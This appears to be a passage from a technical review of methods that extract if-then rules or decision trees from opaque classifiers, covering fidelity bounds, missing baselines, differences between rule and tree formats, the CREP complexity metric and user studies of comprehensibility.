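Tekin (2026), in *Fuzzy Rule-Based Explanations for Tabular Black-Box Classifiers*, extracts fuzzy rules with terms such as "low" and "high". The baselines were a decision tree trained on the black-box model's predictions and three popular methods that explain single predictions: SHAP, LIME and Anchors. SHAP and LIME score the importance of each feature, while Anchors produces rules, which covered only 22.8% of test inputs on average. On classification tasks, the fidelity of the fuzzy rules and the tree was statistically equivalent to within five points, but the fuzzy rules did much worse than the tree when the model predicted a number (0.422 against 0.840 on house prices).

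### Why the four remain baselines

The four are convenient baselines. They need only query access to the model, describe the whole model and produce if-then rules or a tree that can be converted into them, so the same measures of fidelity and size apply to all four. Researchers can also use Vilone and Longo's scores and code instead of reimplementing algorithms from papers that are 14 to 31 years old. These reasons for choosing the four would hold even if the algorithms performed poorly, and any fault in the shared code would affect every new comparison that uses it.

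Kopanja and colleagues call the four a strong, extensively studied baseline. Both studies they cite for this are by Vilone and Longo, and Longo also co-authored the CORTEX paper. Longo seems to have co-authored every study that ran all four together. Kopanja and Savić work in Novi Sad, so the practice has spread from Dublin to a second university, but only through a collaboration.

Other papers usually mention only one of the four, or none. *Fidex and FidexGlo* (2025) describes REFNE and its limit of three conditions per rule, but compares its own rules with those of methods such as RuleFit and RuleCOSI, which simplify large collections of decision trees. *An Interpretable Rule Creation Method for Black-Box Models based on Surrogate Trees* (2024) also compares its method with RuleFit and RuleCOSI. *xDNN(ASP)* uses ECLAIRE, a newer extractor for deep networks, as its baseline.

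TREPAN has been the most influential of the four. Karim and Zhou mention a credit-risk study in which it classified applicants more accurately than C4.5 and logistic regression. Kopanja and colleagues cite a 2007 credit-scoring study that used TREPAN and C4.5 to extract rules from support vector machines, another type of opaque classifier, and found TREPAN better on average but slower. *GLEAMS* (2024) and Tekin both trace the idea of approximating a complex model with a tree back to Craven and Shavlik. But recent papers that credit TREPAN, such as those by Tekin and by Gagliardi and colleagues, often run an ordinary tree instead. An ordinary tree is easier to run and often has high fidelity, but its results don't show how well TREPAN's own tests and queries would have worked.

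### The missing control

None of the experiments with CORTEX, the argumentation-based method or RaMiCo includes a tree or rule learner trained on the true classes and scored for its fidelity to the network. Without this control, it is impossible to tell how much an extractor gains from access to the network. Two accurate models agree on most inputs even if neither has any connection to the other. If the network has accuracy A and the other model has accuracy B on the same inputs, then

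A + B − 1 ≤ fidelity ≤ 1 − |A − B|

If a network and the rules extracted from it have accuracies of 95% and 93%, the rules' fidelity to the network is between 88% and 98%. An extractor with 90% fidelity may therefore have learned nothing from the network that it couldn't have learned from the data.

The upper limit on a directly trained tree's fidelity can sometimes show that extraction helped. In Craven and Shavlik's heart-disease experiment, the network was 84.5% accurate and C4.5, trained on the true diagnoses, was 71.0% accurate. C4.5 can't have agreed with the network on more than 86.5% of patients, and TREPAN agreed on 94.1%. For their other three datasets, the limit for C4.5 is higher than TREPAN's fidelity, so the published figures don't show whether extraction helped. *xDNN(ASP)* also reports a directly trained tree that was 84.4% accurate. The paper's best network was 96.3% accurate,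 which limits the tree's fidelity to 88.1% if the test data were comparable. The extracted rules' fidelity must have been at least 90.3%.

The CORTEX study contains one such control by accident. The network for the mushroom data made no mistakes, so its labels were the true classes, and the plain tree trained on them was the same as one trained on the original data. That tree matched the network perfectly with 16 rules, while C4.5Rule-PANE needed 1,575.

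A 2023 experiment tested the idea directly, though not with any of the four. It compared GLocalX, which merges explanations of single predictions into rules for the whole model, with JRip, a version of the rule learner RIPPER, which learned only from the data. The opaque models were random forests. On the census data, JRip's rules were both more accurate and more faithful to the forest than GLocalX's best rules. On the other datasets, the two were about equal, with JRip slightly ahead. The two methods' rules were often very different, even when their fidelity was similar.

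The comparison was not quite fair, because JRip learned from 80% of the data, including the part used to train the forest, while GLocalX learned from only 20%. With four times as many examples, a rule learner might well do better even if access to the forest is useful. Still, the result means that proponents of extraction need to show it has an advantage over learning rules directly from the data. If rules learned from the data match a network just as well as extracted rules do, a user who wants an accurate and readable model has little reason to train the network.

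A model trained on the data doesn't describe the network, however often the two agree. Suppose a network wrongly predicts "healthy" for every patient under 30 who has a certain disease. Rules learned from the network's predictions can include "if age is below 30, then healthy", which would show a doctor the problem. Rules learned from the true diagnoses would classify those patients correctly, so the doctor wouldn't see the network's error. If such patients are rare, the two rule sets could have almost the same fidelity.

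Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, shows how much a linear model trained to copy a neural network can differ from one trained directly on the data. The models predicted medical insurance costs and were scored by R², the share of the variation in one set of numbers that another accounts for. The copy reached an R² of 0.92 against the network's predictions but only 0.67 against the true costs. The linear model trained on the true costs reached 0.78 against them, and the network itself 0.87. Some gap between the linear models is expected, since only the second was fitted to the true costs, but it means that neither can replace the other. Eshbaugh warns against treating a faithful copy as a guide to the data, and the same warning applies to treating a good model of the data as a guide to the network.

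This reply is strongest for extractors that query the network on new inputs. If an extractor only relabels the training data and the network classifies all of it correctly, the labels stay the same, so extraction gives the same rules as learning them directly from the data.

Kozielski, Sikora and Wawrowski (2024), in *Towards consistency of rule-based explainer and black box model*, built the missing control into their study. On 30 datasets, they compared rules learned from a model's answers with rules learned from the original classes. They also checked whether the rules and the model relied on the same features, and designed a rule learner that takes the model's own ranking of features into account. They note that researchers seldom use Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance:

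kappa = (fidelity − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the fidelity we would expect if the rules assigned classes at random, but each as often as they do now. For credit card default in 2021, RxREN's rules gave every case the same class, so fidelity and chance agreement are both 92.5% and kappa is zero.

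## How tree-based and rule-based explanations differ

Fidelity and kappa depend only on the classes an explanation assigns, so two explanations can have identical scores and still be very different to read. Three of the four algorithms reproduce the example network perfectly, each in its own format.

| Algorithm | Output for the example network | Conditions | Inputs that satisfy several rules | Inputs left to the default | Fidelity |
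|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREPAN | if at least two of a, b and c, then yes; if not, then no | 3 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| C4.5Rule-PANE | if a and b, then yes; if a and c, then yes; if b and c, then yes; otherwise no | 6 | 1 | 4 | 100% |
| REFNE | the same three rules for "yes"; if not a and not b, then no; if not a and not c, then no; if not b and not c, then no | 12 | 2 | 0 | 100% |
| RxREN | if a and b and c, then yes; otherwise no | 3 | 0 | 7 | 62.5% |

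Dropping one condition would raise RxREN's fidelity to 75%.

### Overlaps, conflicts and gaps

The outcomes of each test in a tree are mutually exclusive, so every input follows one path to one leaf. A tree therefore always gives exactly one answer, even if it describes the network badly. Separate rules may give an input more than one answer, or none.

Suppose a rule learner described the example network with "if a, then yes" and "if not b, then no". An input with a but not b satisfies both rules, which give different classes, and an input with b but not a satisfies neither. The usual remedy is to order the rules, apply the first one that matches, and add a default class for inputs that match none. But for inputs with a but not b, the network's output depends on c, so either order gives the wrong class for one of the two values of c.

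Overlap between rules that agree can be informative. When a, b and c are all yes, three of REFNE's rules apply, and if any one input changed, one of those three would still apply.

*Interpretable Decision Sets* (Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, 2016) uses the term "decision set" for a set of independent if-then rules, which is also a fair description of REFNE's output. A tree can't have gaps or overlaps, which lower a rule set's scores on two of the metrics Vilone and Longo used. TREPAN's perfect completeness in their comparison therefore came from its format, and a tree with randomly chosen tests would have had the same score.

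### Rules that depend on earlier rules

In an ordered list, each rule applies only if no earlier rule has applied. The order makes no difference in C4.5Rule-PANE's list for the example network, because its three rules give the same class, but it matters a great deal when the classes differ.

*Why Do Tree Ensemble Approximators Not Outperform the Recursive-Rule eXtraction Algorithm?* (2024) prints a list for the bank marketing data that RuleCOSI+, a successor to RuleCOSI, extracted from an ensemble of trees. Written out in words, it is

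1. if the last campaign did not succeed with this customer, the phone call lasted at most 351.5 seconds and the month is not October, then no
2. if the last campaign did not succeed, the call lasted at most 645.5 seconds and the customer is at most 70.5 years old, then no
3. otherwise yes.

Only the last line of the list predicts that a customer will accept the offer, and it has no conditions of its own. To find out who will accept, a reader has to negate both earlier rules and combine the results, which few people could do at a glance. The list predicts "yes" if the last campaign succeeded, if the call lasted more than 645.5 seconds, or if the customer is over 70.5 and the call either lasted more than 351.5 seconds or took place in October. A decision tree for the same data has three leaves and predicts "yes" if the call lasted more than 631.5 seconds or the last campaign succeeded.

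RxREN's output has the same weakness, because it is also an ordered list with a default.

### Reading one case, one class or the main inputs

A tree is convenient for checking a single case. If a patient has a and c but not b, an ordinary tree for the example network tests a, then b, then c, and the reader can ignore every other branch. With a list of rules, the reader has to search for one that applies.

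In *EUCA* (2021), a study of how people without technical training react to different kinds of explanation, one participant called the decision tree "the most logical one". Another, looking at house prices, wanted the tree to show where their own house was. The study suggests highlighting the branch for that house or leaving out the others. The tree had only two features and two layers, but one participant still thought it would be hard to explain to their family.

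Rules are better for seeing everything that leads to one class. Vilone and Longo describe how to get this from a tree: join the tests on each path with "and", then join the paths to the same class with "or". For the example network, "yes" becomes

(a and b) or (a and not b and c) or (not a and b and c).

The conditions "not b" and "not a" appear only because the tree tests a first and b second. A reader could easily conclude that not having b counts in favour of "yes". C4.5 Rule removes both conditions, so its list describes the class better than the original tree does.

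An input's position in a tree can also mislead readers about its importance. All three inputs matter equally to the example network, but an ordinary tree has input a at the root because the program broke a tie. TREPAN's single test treats the three inputs alike. RxREN's rule is wrong about how the inputs combine, but it includes all of them.

Trees have an advantage when an input matters only for some cases. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, extracted a tree from a random forest that predicted diabetes risk. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the tree classified those with certain unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection, as low risk. A physician suggested that these patients had recently seen a doctor, who might have advised them on lowering their risk. Abdominal pain had almost no correlation with high risk over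 all patients (0.008), but in this group the correlation was −0.098. None of the diagnoses in that part of the tree were among the forest's 40 most influential features, so a ranking of features would have missed the pattern.

### Repeated subtrees

An ordinary tree for the example network tests c in two places, once after "a, not b" and once after "not a, b". The two subtrees are identical, but two branches of a tree cannot share a subtree, so a reader has to compare the two copies to notice that the network does the same thing in both cases.

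The repetition can get much worse as rules are added. The rules "if a and b, then yes" and "if c and d, then yes", with "no" as the default, contain four conditions. A tree that checks a and b first needs six internal nodes, because it has to test c and d once for when a is false and again for when a is true but b is false. Each further rule of this kind roughly doubles the tree, so five rules with ten conditions need 62 internal nodes. TREPAN can represent the same five rules with five nodes by testing each pair of conditions at a single node.

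Another solution is to let branches rejoin. *Comprehensible Credit-Scoring Knowledge Visualization Using Decision Tables and Diagrams* (Mues, Huysmans and colleagues, 2004) redraws if-then rules extracted from a neural network as decision diagrams, which generalise trees by allowing several branches to lead to the same node. The diagram for the five rules needs only ten nodes, one for each condition. Since the redrawing happens after extraction, a user could apply it to the output of any of the four algorithms.

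### Why the number of rules misleads

TREPAN's test for the example network becomes three rules when written without "at least". In general, an m-of-n test on separate yes/no features expands into one rule for every way of choosing m conditions from n:

C(n, m) = n! / (m! × (n − m)!)

The smallest ordinary decision tree for an m-of-n test, which checks whether at least m of n conditions hold, has C(n + 1, m) leaves. A decision diagram needs only m × (n − m + 1) nodes, because it only has to track how many conditions have held so far.

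| Test | Rules for "yes" | Leaves in an ordinary tree | Nodes in a decision diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-3 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| 4-of-10 | 210 | 330 | 28 |
| 5-of-10 | 252 | 462 | 30 |
| 11-of-13 | 78 | 364 | 33 |
| 14-of-28 | 40,116,600 | 77,558,760 | 210 |

The 4-of-10 test has the same form as the root of the heart-disease tree in Craven's thesis, and the last two rows match the tests in its tree for protein-coding DNA. The DNA tree has two internal nodes, but writing it as plain rules would take tens of millions of them. Comparing TREPAN's number of leaves with C4.5Rule-PANE's number of rules is therefore a poor way to judge which explanation is longer.

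However, the expansion overstates the difficulty, because a reader can understand "at least five of these ten" without reading 252 rules. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Using Expressive Boolean Formulas* treats "at least" as a basic operator alongside "and" and "or", and gives examples in which the resulting formulas are more compact than decision trees. But a compact test can still be a lot of work to apply. For a 14-of-28 test, a reader may have to check all 28 conditions and count how many hold, and the conditions may be unrelated. *Concept Tree* (2019) modifies TREPAN to build its tests around groups of related features, but does not check with readers whether this helps.

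A huge set of rules can also give short explanations of individual cases. *Interpretable DNFs* (2025) notes in its abstract that a single rule is enough to explain a positive decision, so the explanation is never longer than the longest rule. (DNF stands for "disjunctive normal form", in which rules for one class are joined by "or".) Under a 5-of-10 test, five conditions that hold are enough to explain any "yes", and six that don't hold are enough to explain any "no". The test's 252 rules are therefore unreadable as a global explanation but usable for one patient at a time, provided software finds the relevant rule.

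### A metric for comparing lists with trees

The 2024 paper that prints the bank list also proposes a metric that takes the format into account. It is called CREP, for "Complexity of Rules with Empirical Probability", and estimates how many conditions lie behind an average prediction:

CREP = sum over all rules of (conditions in the rule × share of the training data it covers)

For a tree, the conditions are those on the path to the leaf. In an ordered list, each rule's conditions also include those of every rule before it. In an unordered set with a default rule, the default's conditions include those of all the other rules. A lower score is better.

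The three lines of the bank list cover 74.4%, 14.8% and 10.9% of customers, and the tree's three leaves cover 89.1%, 2.5% and 8.4%.

CREP of the list = 3 × 0.744 + 6 × 0.148 + 6 × 0.109 = 3.77

CREP of the tree = 2 × 0.891 + 2 × 0.025 + 1 × 0.084 = 1.92

A simple average of conditions per rule is 2 for the list and 1.67 for the tree, so it shows little of this difference.

The CREP paper compared several methods on ten two-class datasets. The table gives the averages for a plain decision tree trained on the data, RuleCOSI+, and Re-RX with J48graft, which extracts rules from a small neural network and treats categorical and numeric features separately.

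| Method | Format | Number of rules | CREP |
|---|---|---|---|
| RuleCOSI+ | ordered list | 2.97 | 3.66 |
| Plain decision tree | tree | 3.42 | 1.57 |
| Re-RX with J48graft | rules from trees | 6.90 | 1.67 |

RuleCOSI+ has the fewest rules and the highest CREP, while Re-RX with J48graft has more than twice as many rules and less than half the CREP. The paper concludes that trees, or rules derived from them, are the better choice when interpretability matters. However, RuleCOSI+ predicted best, and the experiment tuned every method for few rules rather than low CREP.

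CREP also overstates how many conditions a reader must check in a list. On the example network, with all inputs equally common, an ordinary tree scores 2.5 and C4.5Rule-PANE's list, read in order, scores 4.75. The default contributes 3 of those 4.75 points because CREP counts all six earlier conditions toward it. But one failed condition rules out a rule, and any two "no" values rule out all three rules, so a reader can confirm a "no" prediction by checking two inputs.

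The paper defines a second version of CREP, macro-CREP, for data in which one class is rare. It adds up the rule scores for each class, then averages the totals. As printed, the formula measures coverage over the whole dataset, so the result equals the ordinary CREP divided by the number of classes, and the rare class gets no extra weight. Measuring coverage within each class would fix this. On the bank data, the corrected calculation would give an average of 3.5 conditions for a "no" from the list and six for a "yes".

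CREP also doesn't account for what the conditions mean. The paper argues that numeric thresholds are harder to understand than categories, and gives the example of a rule about German credit applicants with a limit of 10,841.5 on the amount of credit. CREP counts that condition the same as "has no current account". It doesn't measure fidelity either. The rule "if a and b, then yes, otherwise no" scores 2 on the example network, better than the ordinary tree, although it is wrong on a quarter of the inputs.

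### Experiments with readers

Metrics like these are guesses about what people find difficult, but a few experiments have tested readers directly. In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, Huysmans and colleagues (2011) gave people problems to solve with decision tables, binary trees, ordinary if-then rules and oblique rules. A decision table lists combinations of values with their classes, like the eight-row table for the example network. An oblique rule combines several weighted inputs in one condition. An m-of-n test is a simple case. If "yes" counts as 1, 2-of-{a,b,c} means a + b + c ≥ 2.

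Participants were significantly more accurate, faster and more confident with tables than with the other formats, and clearly preferred them in a vote afterwards. None of the four algorithms produces a table, but a user can turn a small set of rules into one, as Mues and colleagues did with their credit-scoring rules. Full tables soon become impractical as the number of inputs grows, since ten yes/no inputs require 1,024 rows.

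Bastani and colleagues compared trees with rules more directly. They recruited 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning and showed each two explanations of diabetes predictions, a tree with 31 nodes and an ordered list of rules. The students answered five questions about each explanation and did significantly better with the tree (p = 0.02), even though it was much larger.

Students had the most trouble with the order of the rules. One question required them to see that only the first three lines of the list mattered for patients who took arthritis medication. Only 65% got it right, compared with 91% for the corresponding question about the tree, a difference of about 12 students. Bastani and colleagues had to adapt the questions to each explanation, so differences between the questions may account for some of the gap. However, they note that Lakkaraju and colleagues had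 already found the same difficulty with lists.

In a second test, about a program that balances a pole on a cart, the students compared a tree with a decision set, whose rules don't depend on order. The difference was no longer significant. This is consistent with order causing the trouble, but the test had only three questions and used a different task.

The only experiment with TREPAN's own trees is the user study of TREPAN Reloaded, the version that favours general concepts. Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues (2021) recruited 63 students, friends and acquaintances for *Using ontologies to enhance human understandability of global post-hoc explanations*. Thirty-four saw trees about loans and 29 saw trees about heart disease, and the trees had up to 30 internal nodes. Participants had to classify a case, judge a general statement (such as whether education affects a man's eligibility for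 a loan) and find a change that would alter a decision.

| Task | Correct, TREPAN | Correct, TREPAN Reloaded | Seconds, TREPAN | Seconds, TREPAN Reloaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify a case | 87% | 94% | 43.3 | 24.3 |
| Judge a general statement | 78% | 90% | 28.4 | 21.3 |
| Find a change that alters the decision | 49% | 67% | 117.5 | 57.8 |

TREPAN Reloaded did better than standard TREPAN on every task, though its fidelity was about one point lower on heart disease and almost the same on loans. The choice of features affects how well people understand a tree of a given size. Most people could follow a path through a standard TREPAN tree, but half couldn't work out what to change, which requires comparing paths.

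Larger trees led to slower and less accurate answers. However, Confalonieri and colleagues measured size by leaves and branches, so a tree with one 14-of-28 test would count as no more complex than a tree with one simple test. Research on size is also mixed. *An evaluation of the human interpretability of explanation* cites studies in which larger models were sometimes easier to interpret, and one in which people found it harder to predict a model's output from a longer explanation.

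Skirzynski, Ustun and Glassman come closest to comparing TREPAN's single test with C4.5Rule-PANE's list in *What do we even know about interpretability?*. They showed people the same model either as rules joined by "or" or as a score function, which adds up points as an m-of-n test does. Although the two versions were logically equivalent, people relied more on the score function and made more serious errors with it. When the points were not whole numbers, the score function looked more complicated, and people behaved much as they did with the rules. A simple format may therefore encourage people to trust a model too much, which would be a particular concern for TREPAN's compact tests.

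None of these experiments used rules from C4.5Rule-PANE, REFNE or RxREN, so their results can't be used to rank the four algorithms. Their trees had at most 30 internal nodes, whereas C4.5Rule-PANE produced at least 397 rules on every dataset in 2021, more than a reader could be expected to follow in any format. Most of the questions also tested whether people understood the explanation rather than the model behind it. Bastani and colleagues did check the correct answers to four of their diabetes questions against the random forest. All four answers from the tree matched, but only three of the four from the list did, so a student could read the list correctly and still be wrong about the forest. Similarly, RxREN's rule for the example network is easy to understand but wrong about three of the eight inputs. A fair test of the four algorithms would give people each one's output for the same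 network and ask them to predict the network's answers on new cases.
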